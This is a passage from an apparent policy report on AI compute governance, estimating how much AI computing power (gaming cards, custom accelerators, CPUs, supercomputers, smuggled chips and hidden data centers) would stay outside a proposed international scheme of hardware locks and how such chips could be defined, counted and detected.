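Today's cards are faster than those of 2020, especially at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. If 700,000 people each lent an average gaming card, the network would have a peak computing power of about 70,000 H100e, or 0.35% of the paper total. Even if it ran around the clock as efficiently as a data center, it would do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, less than half of what was used to train Grok 4. It would be less efficient than that because volunteers join and leave when they like. Diskin and colleagues also found that, with several hundred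 active participants, at least one had network trouble in most rounds of training.

Payment might attract more people than altruism does. Many owners of gaming cards used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum while that was profitable, so a project that paid its participants could gather more than 70,000 H100e. But a project that paid millions of people to help train a model would be very hard to keep secret from a rival state.

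### The case for an exemption

Aarne and Petrie propose exempting consumer cards partly because the cards are scattered among many owners. They think training a model near the state of the art across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible, so only someone who gathers the cards in one place would be a concern. That person would have to buy them, and the purchases would be more obvious the larger their share of the market. Inspectors could also ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Aarne and Petrie expect that inspections and intelligence agencies would quickly catch a state or large company that used consumer cards on a large scale.

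They also argue that recalling existing cards would be impractical, and that without a recall, limits on new cards would do little to hinder misuse. This is hard to dispute, because even a programme that collected 90% of the world's gaming cards would leave about 2 million H100e with their owners. It would also have to deal with tens of millions of households, whereas five companies own most AI accelerators. There is also a civil-liberties argument for limiting hardware enforcement to specialised AI chips and keeping it off people's personal devices.

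If an exemption looked too generous, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on consumer chips that have fast networking or can run any software. The tax would give manufacturers a reason to make most gaming hardware more like a console.

### Where the argument is weaker

Aarne and Petrie also claim that there are probably too few consumer GPUs for stockpiling to work, citing the IAPS study. The study, however, estimates that a well-funded Chinese effort could assemble a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. IAPS expected such a stockpile to fall short of the frontier and provide at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips. But if a million cards matched the performance of 330,000 H100s, they would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, twice the computation used to train Grok 4.

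The cards would also be cheap. IAPS found that high-end gaming cards offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Evidence Shows AI-Driven Companies Are Buying up Gaming GPUs* describes a purchase that fits this estimate. George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma AI, spent around $60,000 on AMD gaming cards with a combined 16-bit peak of 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At $25,000 each, H100s with the same peak would have cost about $185,000.

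Whether anyone would notice bulk buying depends on who is buying and who is watching. IAPS considered its largest scenario implausible because the US government would notice the imports and tighten its export rules. That safeguard would not work if the United States were the country under suspicion. The US government would not need to buy cards in shops, since one American company designs the chips in 94% of them and could divert some before they reached a distributor.

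Market statistics would probably not reveal a modest diversion. Jon Peddie Research first put shipments for the last quarter of 2025 at 11.5 million, as reprinted in I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026), and later at 11.9 million, a revision of 400,000 cards. A shortage of the top model would be easier to spot, and so would the building that housed the cards. A million RTX 5090s would draw almost 0.6 gigawatts, or up to 1.2 with cooling and other equipment. The exemption is therefore reasonably safe against a secret project of a million cards, mainly because of the electricity it would need, but much less safe against one of 50,000, which would draw about 60 megawatts and do the work of some 17,000 H100s.

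A tax on networking would have little effect on this. Gaming cards already lack fast direct links. Even after Nvidia removed them, IAPS expected a gaming card to train at about a third of a data-centre chip's speed. A state could also connect its computers through separate network adapters, which a rule about graphics cards would not cover.

An exemption also fits some agreements better than others. Aarne and Petrie want to govern the frontier as it advances, so they can tolerate small clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to stop AI from passing a fixed level of capability, and would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. About 48 top gaming cards have the same peak performance as 16 H100s, and a buyer of 48 cards would not stand out in sales records. The proposal also warns that if algorithms keep improving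 at their historical rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It proposes restricting AI research rather than monitoring people's home computers, on the grounds that such monitoring is morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals and other malicious actors could use a few gaming cards to run or adapt models. They think the threat is small as long as the weights of powerful models stay secret, but the weights of open-weight models are public.

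### Two attempts to restrict gaming cards

Nvidia has tried to limit one use of its gaming cards. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying cards faster than shops could restock them, it announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect the calculation used to mine Ethereum and run it at about half speed, without slowing games. That May, it extended the limiter to newly made cards of several other models.

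Within weeks of the first launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver without the limiter. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed during 2021 and all of it by May 2022. That September, Ethereum stopped using mining and demand for graphics cards fell sharply, according to Tom's Hardware.

A similar limiter for AI would be harder to design. Ethereum mining was a single, fixed calculation, but AI training takes many forms. Games also now use neural networks to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so slowing all such arithmetic would make the cards worse for gaming. Nvidia could still make cards somewhat worse at training. IAPS reports that the company has already limited the AI performance of some consumer cards, which gives businesses a reason to buy its more expensive data-centre chips.

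US export rules issued in October 2023 set a performance threshold that the RTX 4090 exceeded, so selling it to China required a licence. The Commerce Department could grant an exception because the card was not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". Nvidia soon introduced a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that fell below the threshold. Meanwhile, resellers reportedly hoarded the original to sell to Chinese buyers.

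The rules show that a government can regulate the sale of a consumer card without banning it from shops at home. But they covered only the fastest model, applied only at the border and did not affect cards already in China. IAPS nevertheless advised the United States to keep the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now, because chip designers could design around every purely technical definition it knew of.

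### The memory shortage of 2026

The AI boom is now holding back the supply of new gaming cards, because graphics card manufacturers compete with the builders of AI data centers for memory. Peddie (2026) reports in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* that shipments fell 9.9% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, whereas over the past ten years they have risen by an average of 13.6% between those quarters. Peddie blames higher prices for memory and other components, and adds that many gamers had bought early to avoid them.

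The firm expects annual shipments to fall to 33.6 million by 2028, a quarter below the 2025 level. At 0.1 H100e per card, the cards shipped in 2028 would provide about 1.1 million fewer H100e than those shipped in 2025. Peddie also thinks manufacturers may stop increasing the memory on each card for a while, which would limit the size of model a single card can hold.

The shortage slightly helps an agreement on locks because it slows the growth of unlocked consumer hardware and makes a stockpile more expensive and easier to notice. It doesn't remove the cards people already own, and owners who can't afford a replacement will probably keep them longer. Locks on AI accelerators could also increase demand for gaming cards, as cryptocurrency mining did in 2021. Shipments reached 12.7 million in the third quarter of that year despite Nvidia's mining limiter, according to figures reprinted by TechPowerUp.

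## Ordinary processors, custom chips and the legal definition of an AI chip

An agreement to lock AI chips has to define an AI chip, because almost any processor can do some neural-network arithmetic. The most developed definition is entry 3A090 of the US export control list, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Aarne and Petrie treat the entry as evidence that a workable definition is possible, though they don't suggest copying its exact thresholds into an international agreement.

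### How the US definition works

The entry relies on two numbers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formulas for both. The first, total processing performance (TPP), measures how fast one chip can do the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, which is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a third:

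TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number).

The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually include it, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the number of bits. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip's score varies by number format, the highest score counts.

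The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. It leaves out silicon made with older, flat transistors. The two numbers together decide whether 3A090 covers a data-centre chip:

| TPP | Performance density at which 3A090 covers the chip |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Never |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 or more |
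| 4,800 or more | Any |

The last criterion is purpose. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker did not design or market it for data centers, so the rule does not cover most gaming cards.

Nvidia's H100 and H20 show how the test works. The H20 is a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China, and both use a piece of silicon of about 814 square millimetres. Their peak 16-bit speeds are 989.5 and 148 trillion operations per second:

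H100: TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and density = 15,832 / 814 = 19.4

H20: TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368, and density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

The H100 is far above the threshold. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, so 3A090 would cover it only if its density were 3.2 or more, and its density is lower than that.

### Chips designed to fit under the line

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt at this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both a speed equivalent to at least 4,800 TPP and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia's A100 just met both thresholds. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but links of only 400 GB per second. It then modified the H100 in much the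 same way to make the H800.

Epoch AI dates the first A800 shipments to the same month as the rule. The A800 and H800 brought in about a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until the United States banned them a year later. Buyers reportedly paid about as much for H800 servers as for H100 servers, which suggests they didn't consider the H800's slower links a serious handicap.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped its link-speed test and added one for performance density. It explained that chips below the old threshold were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. The density test was meant to keep buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", according to the National Law Review. The new rule took effect in mid-November, and the H20 began shipping the following February.

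Analysts cited by Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. Their combined peak speed equaled that of about 150,000 H100s. In 90 days they could do roughly 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4's training took. The US government blocked further H20 exports in April 2025.

Aarne and Petrie judge that the 2023 revision successfully covered the relevant chips, because smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. That is hard to accept without qualification, given the million H20s. The revision did force compliant chips to give up much more performance. The H20 had 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100, whereas the A800 had matched the A100. At about $12,000 each, H20s cost $80,000 per H100e, more than three times as much as H100s. But the H20 had more memory than the H100, and faster memory, so it was better suited to running finished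 models than its TPP suggests.

US policy has since loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives AMD's MI325X a TPP of 20,800. The bureau set the threshold to include chips already on sale, so AMD did not design the MI325X to fit it. The policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, so new chips cannot be designed to qualify.

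### Where to draw a line for locks

The A800 and H20 suggest that chips just under a lock threshold would appear within months if customers wanted them. Chipmakers could have a stronger incentive to design them than they did under export controls. Nvidia redesigned its chips for a market that brought in 13% to 20% of its revenue, whereas a lock requirement would affect buyers everywhere, including domestic ones. A leading state that wanted to keep some unlocked capacity would also have little reason to discourage such designs.

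How powerful these chips could be depends on the legal test. A threshold of 4,800 TPP with no density test would permit unlocked chips of up to 0.30 H100e each. The density test makes powerful unlocked chips wasteful of silicon. A chip just under 2,400 TPP needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon to stay below the density limit. That is nearly as much as an H100 uses, for only 15% of the speed. A chip just under 4,800 TPP would need 3,000 square millimetres.

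However, density does not matter for chips that score below 1,600. Ten chips just under that score would match an H100's peak speed and could use about the same total area of silicon. Their owner would still have to give each one memory and link them together, so they would be less useful than one H100. Ansari points out that export controls are based on the assumption that governments can stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but give governments no way to do it.

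A lock threshold could be lower than an export threshold, because a lock, unlike an export ban, still lets the company sell the chip. Aarne and Petrie make a similar argument for requiring owners to register weaker data-centre chips, since a registry costs little. But the lower the threshold, the more ordinary hardware it covers.

An agreement would also need a way to check the scores. Under 3A090, a chip's speed is the highest figure its manufacturer advertises, which would not satisfy a suspicious rival. The January 2026 policy is stricter and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves for China. Two rival states could use a similar procedure with a laboratory that both trusted.

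Chips can also be checked at the factory. Under the 2025 rule, a factory that makes an advanced processor for another company must presume that 3A090 covers it. An approved designer can overcome the presumption by certifying the chip's scores. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Transistor count is easier to verify than speed but less precise. A chip with 30 billion transistors that used them as effectively as the H100 uses its 80 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, well over the threshold.

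In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways designers in certain countries can overcome this presumption. The same rule also introduced a threshold for whole sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China and certain other countries. Linked data centers count as one. The rule applies only to chips that 3A090 already covers, so a site equipped entirely with chips just below the 3A090 threshold would not be covered. A site-wide limit in a lock agreement would have to count those chips too.

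### Custom accelerators

A lock scheme that covered only Nvidia chips would miss a large part of the market. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had supplied about 65% of the world's cumulative AI computing capacity and Google about 18%. If every Nvidia chip had carried a lock by then, about 7 million of the world's 20 million H100e would still have been unlocked.

Google's chips are also gaining ground. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists fourth-quarter 2025 shipments of 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei, which puts Google's share at about 22%. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total, using only about 800,000 chips, or 2.5 H100e each.

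Google no longer reserves these chips for its own use. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Anthropic wanted at least a million of them. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and is increasing shipments of one for Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Meta and Microsoft have so far made far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI leaves their chips out of its ownership estimates.

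Export-control entry 3A090 isn't tied to a single vendor because it defines chips by what they can do. A note to the entry names TPUs, neural processors and application-specific chips among the types it covers. But an export rule doesn't reach the many TPUs that Google installs in its own American data centers, so a lock requirement would have to apply when the chips are made to cover them.

Extending the lock to custom chips is feasible because few companies are involved. Broadcom turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops its Trainium chips with help from companies such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. The engineering is harder, because each chip family would need its own version of the lock and a rival would have to inspect every version. If Google's version were a year late, the TPUs made that year would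 add at least 8 million H100e to the unlocked stock at the late-2026 production rate.

### Inference chips, reprogrammable chips and server processors

Other kinds of processor provide much less AI arithmetic for the money. The table uses manufacturers' specifications and approximate list or reported prices for the chip or card alone. The figures for the two server processors are calculated at their base clock speeds.

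| Chip | Type | TPP | H100e | Price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | AI accelerator | 15,832 | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Groq LPU | Inference chip | 6,000 | 0.38 | $20,000 | $53,000 |
| Intel Xeon 8592+ | Server processor with matrix units | 2,000 | 0.13 | $11,600 | $92,000 |
| AMD EPYC 9654 | Server processor | 240 | 0.015 | $11,800 | $790,000 |
| AMD Alveo U200 | Reprogrammable chip | 150 | 0.009 | $9,000 | $960,000 |

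Inference chips are accelerators optimised for running finished models. The first chip from the American company Groq has only 0.23 GB of memory, all of it on the processor. Having the memory there makes the chip very quick to respond, but a 200 GB model needs about 870 of these chips, compared with three H100s. Groq is one of the small makers missing from the total of 20 million H100e.

An exemption for inference chips would be risky even if an agreement aimed only to limit training. Modern training includes long stretches in which a model generates answers for grading, and an inference chip can do that part. Some inference chips can do more, such as Google's TPU v4i, which handles the 16-bit numbers that training normally uses. The v4i's rating relative to an H100 also depends on the unit. Epoch AI counts each v4i as 0.07 H100e, but by TPP it is worth twice that, because unlike the H100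 it is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

Field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs, are chips whose internal circuits the owner can rearrange after buying them. Telecommunications companies and armed forces use them for jobs too specialised to justify a custom chip. The circuitry that makes them adaptable takes up silicon that a fixed design would use for arithmetic. FPGAs are also hard to classify because their speed depends on the circuit the owner loads. Companies pointed out this problem in the first version of 3A090, and the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with the simpler TPP formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

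Newer FPGAs include fixed blocks for AI arithmetic. AMD's Versal VC1902 reaches 133 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 1,060, below the range that 3A090 covers. A million VC1902s would equal only 67,000 H100e, so FPGAs are a minor source of unlocked computing power.

Server processors (CPUs) are individually weaker than accelerators but far more numerous. Manufacturers ship roughly 12 million servers a year, most with one or two CPUs, so five years of sales comes to perhaps 100 million CPUs. At an assumed average of 0.02 to 0.05 H100e each, they would in theory provide 2 to 5 million H100e. The true average depends mainly on how many of the CPUs have matrix units, the circuits for neural-network arithmetic that Intel added to its server CPUs in 2023.

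Very little of this computing power is available for training. These CPUs run the world's websites, databases and payment systems, and a state could not divert many of them without disrupting its economy. They also read from memory slowly, at about 360 GB per second for the Xeon in the table, compared with 3,350 for an H100. But a CPU server often has more than a terabyte of memory, so a single machine can hold a very large model and run it slowly.

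CPUs also limit how low a lock threshold can go. The Xeon's TPP of 2,000 is comparable to that of the H20. It differs from an accelerator in performance density, because a CPU uses most of its silicon for memory and control circuits. At base speed its density is about 1.3, safely outside 3A090. If it could hold its usual boost speed during matrix work, it would reach a TPP of about 3,000 and a density of 2.0, within the numerical range that 3A090 covers. As designers add more matrix units to CPUs, a low threshold would increasingly require locks on ordinary servers.

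### Scientific supercomputers

Most of the largest scientific supercomputers now get their speed from accelerators, so they belong with the legacy chips. The three largest at US national laboratories in 2025 were El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. By peak 8-bit speed, they provide about 44,000, 54,000 and 7,000 H100e respectively. Their total of about 105,000 is about half a percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of that year.

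Governments own these machines, however, and can reassign them without anyone else's consent. El Capitan alone could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. It is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, so the United States would be very unlikely to give a foreign state a key to it or let foreign inspectors see what it was running. An agreement would probably have to exempt such machines and count them as unlocked.

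Supercomputers without accelerators matter much less. Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest from 2020 to 2022, has about 159,000 CPUs and draws around 30 megawatts. Its peak speed of 4.3 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second matches that of about 2,200 H100s, which would draw 1.5 megawatts. A Japanese team used nearly 14,000 of its CPUs to train Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion weights, on 380 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s could do in 90 days.

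US export rules have a separate measure for whole computers, adjusted peak performance, which adds up the speeds of their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted it to replace an older formula. Adjusted peak performance would be a poor basis for a lock agreement because it counts 64-bit arithmetic, the kind that physical simulations need. A machine can score well on it and still be slow at AI, as Fugaku is.

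### Cryptocurrency mining chips

Bitcoin mining chips add nothing to the total. Mining repeats one fixed calculation, SHA-256, on slightly different inputs until the result is small enough. The calculation adds whole numbers, shifts their bits and compares them. A mining chip has thousands of copies of a circuit that does only these steps. It has no circuits for multiplying the numbers in a neural network, no large memory for weights and no way to load a different program.

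The first version of 3A090 left some doubt about whether it covered Bitcoin chips, because its definition of an operation included manipulating bits. One company complained to the bureau that this could cover any data processing. The 2023 formula counts only multiply-and-add steps, so a Bitcoin chip has a TPP of zero. Unlike Bitcoin chips, the gaming cards that once mined Ethereum can be reused for other computing tasks.

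Mining companies own sites with large electricity connections, which are useful for AI. Several have converted their sites into AI data centers, but they had to buy accelerators to do it.

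## Chips missing from official records

Sales figures show roughly how many AI accelerators exist, but not where each one is. An agreement on locks would need both.

*How to Catch a GPU* gives an idea of how many chips can be traced through public records. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide (a figure that matches Epoch AI's total in H100 equivalents), researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to small known companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, further work could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for.

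Some of the missing chips were smuggled. Others may be at military sites that a government won't open, in stockpiles built before an agreement, or with small owners who never reported them. The evidence for smuggling is by far the strongest.

### Chips diverted in breach of export controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of China's.

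Epoch AI arrived at this number in two ways. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

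Most of these allegations are unproven, so Epoch AI discounts them. It then scales the total up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, most likely about a quarter. Its estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The assumed detection rate is close to a guess, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

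The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Both inputs are very uncertain. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes between 20 and 200 sellers, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Other estimates are somewhat lower. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. The rough agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS one and Epoch AI's second method borrows heavily from it.

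Customs data are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e shipped through Malaysia alone.

Documents that name particular chips record very little of this. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

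Smuggled chips are a bigger problem for the United States than for China, because they are already in China and the United States cannot lock them. But China should worry that so many chips could leave the legal supply chain against the US government's wishes, because a government that wanted to keep some chips off its records could do so more easily than smugglers can.

### Military and intelligence holdings

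There is no public estimate of how many accelerators armed forces and intelligence agencies hold. When they rent computing power from cloud companies, the chips are already in those companies' totals. The rest may be in places that foreign inspectors will not be allowed to enter.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states may be unwilling to include sensitive military data centers in any effort to track chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. He points out that even a state with no secret chips would still have to convince its rivals that it has none.

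Aarne and Petrie accept that it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centers exist, particularly because a government can pressure its own companies to falsify their records. This is a serious weakness when the leading state, the United States, is under suspicion, because China would be relying mainly on records from firms under US jurisdiction. China could check the total number of chips against the records of TSMC in Taiwan and the memory makers in South Korea, but those records would not show where the chips went.

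Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can overcome this kind of distrust. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites closely. But missiles are much larger than AI chips, and there were far fewer of them to count.

### Stockpiles and small holdings

Barnett thinks some states that expect a ban might buy chips before it takes effect. The amounts could be large. Chip designers sold about 19 million H100e in the year to mid-2026, so a buyer that set aside 5% of them would have had nearly a million.

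Two episodes from 2025 suggest how buyers behave when they expect restrictions, though neither clearly shows them stockpiling finished accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* describes a sharp rise in shipments of computer systems from Taiwan to Malaysia before a US export rule that was due in May. An analyst it quotes thought this could be a rush to beat the deadline, but the customs codes don't separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Huawei was still building accelerators that year from a reserve of TSMC-made dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside finished chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected the reserve to run out within nine months. A census that counted only finished accelerators would miss reserves like this one.

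Small holdings may also go unrecorded without anyone hiding them, because universities, start-ups and companies with a few servers may have no reason to report them. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. If 10,000 owners each left 16 H100e off a register, the total would be 160,000 H100e. These would add much less to the risk than the same number in one secret facility, because no one would control them all.

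### How large a secret facility could be

Sites with more chips can be noticed in more ways. A facility with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researcher Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100e has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or hotel's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

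The paper concludes that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but it can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. In five months, a site at the upper end of that range could match the computation used to train Grok 4. A site at the lower end would need about four years. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

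Power use is a less reliable sign of unrecorded chips when a state is hiding the site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. They think a state might be able to generate that much power in secret, because some naval reactors produce more.

Data centers with efficient chips are also harder to detect because they use less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia provides 81,000 H100e with 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. By Epoch AI's figures, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, needs about 0.84 kilowatts per H100e. A Chinese site that used domestic chips would therefore be easier to find than an American one of the same capacity.

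Purchases and staff can also reveal a secret project. One smuggler's order for 2,400 H100s was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, though Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a secret project might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats finding hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones. Its proposed tools include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. It rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear, and says that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

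A government can find hidden chips much more easily on its own territory. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied how electricity data could reveal a site with as few as 16 H100s. Such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and its power use doesn't drop at night. It would stand out if it had its own meter. If it shared a meter with a much larger business, inspectors would have to visit in person, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites are large enough to hide one this way.

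Suppose someone used 131 such sites for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of the 235,000 candidates, the chance that they miss every one is

(1 − f)¹³¹.

The chance that inspectors miss every site falls to 5% when they visit about 2.3% of possible locations a year, or roughly 2,650 visits. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one.

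A power utility has found sites of this size before. In the early 2010s, thousands of illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing power, at perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, located the losses by comparing readings from different points on its grid, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* says an illicit training operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret if investigators combined several methods.

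But Parshall's method relies on trustworthy electricity data, and the paper leaves out sites that generate their own power. The paper is good evidence that a government could police companies and criminals, though it is of little use to a rival that suspects the government itself.

### What public tracking covers

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the institute's public database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. By 3 December, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the figure at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

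Epoch AI has located nearly half of the total using satellite images, building permits and company statements. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, covers the United States best and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It says the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

The 44% figure is also weak evidence of how well the same methods would find a secret site. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from an announcement, a news report or an existing database, and only then looks for it in satellite images. Even at the sites it has found, it often can't tell who is using the chips.

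### How much a missing share could do

Aarne and Petrie expect a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because export rules already require the few companies that hold most of the chips to keep records. They think the unaccounted amount could become comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. Barnett objects that even if most chips are easy to track, the rest may be numerous enough for a large unmonitored training run, so the unaccounted share is the wrong measure.

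The table applies three possible shares of missing chips to the 31 million H100e that existed in mid-2026. The power figures use Parshall's estimate of about 1.6 kilowatts per H100, including cooling. Newer chips could need up to 40% less.

| Missing share | H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Time to match Grok 4's training | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31,000 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 16 months | 50 MW |
| 1% | 310,000 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 7 weeks | 500 MW |
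| 5% | 1.55 million | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10 days | 2,500 MW |

If the stock reaches 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, the same shares will contain about two-thirds more chips.

The arithmetic supports Barnett, but the risk also depends on how the missing chips are distributed. A missing 5% of the world's chips would almost certainly be split among many owners, most of whom could do little with their part, because putting them all in one place would take a site larger than Colossus 2, which nobody could plausibly hide. A rival might have more reason to fear a missing 0.1%, since all of it could be in one government facility.

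*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) calls for verification that gives warning before a violator gains a meaningful advantage. A state with 310,000 hidden H100e could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in seven weeks, so an annual inspection could easily come too late.

Aarne and Petrie's target is also less strict than it sounds. Missing hardware comparable to a million top gaming cards, or about 330,000 H100e, would be around 1% of the mid-2026 stock.

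That may be tolerable in an agreement that governs only the frontier, but Barnett is concerned with a fixed limit on training. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in several proposed agreements. Two would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 330,000 H100e for 90 days. A census that missed less than 1% of chips would just about rule out such runs. The proposal on which Barnett bases his analysis sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 330 H100e could reach in the same time. That is about one in every 100,000 H100e, and no census is likely to be that complete.

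## Training one model on many separate machines

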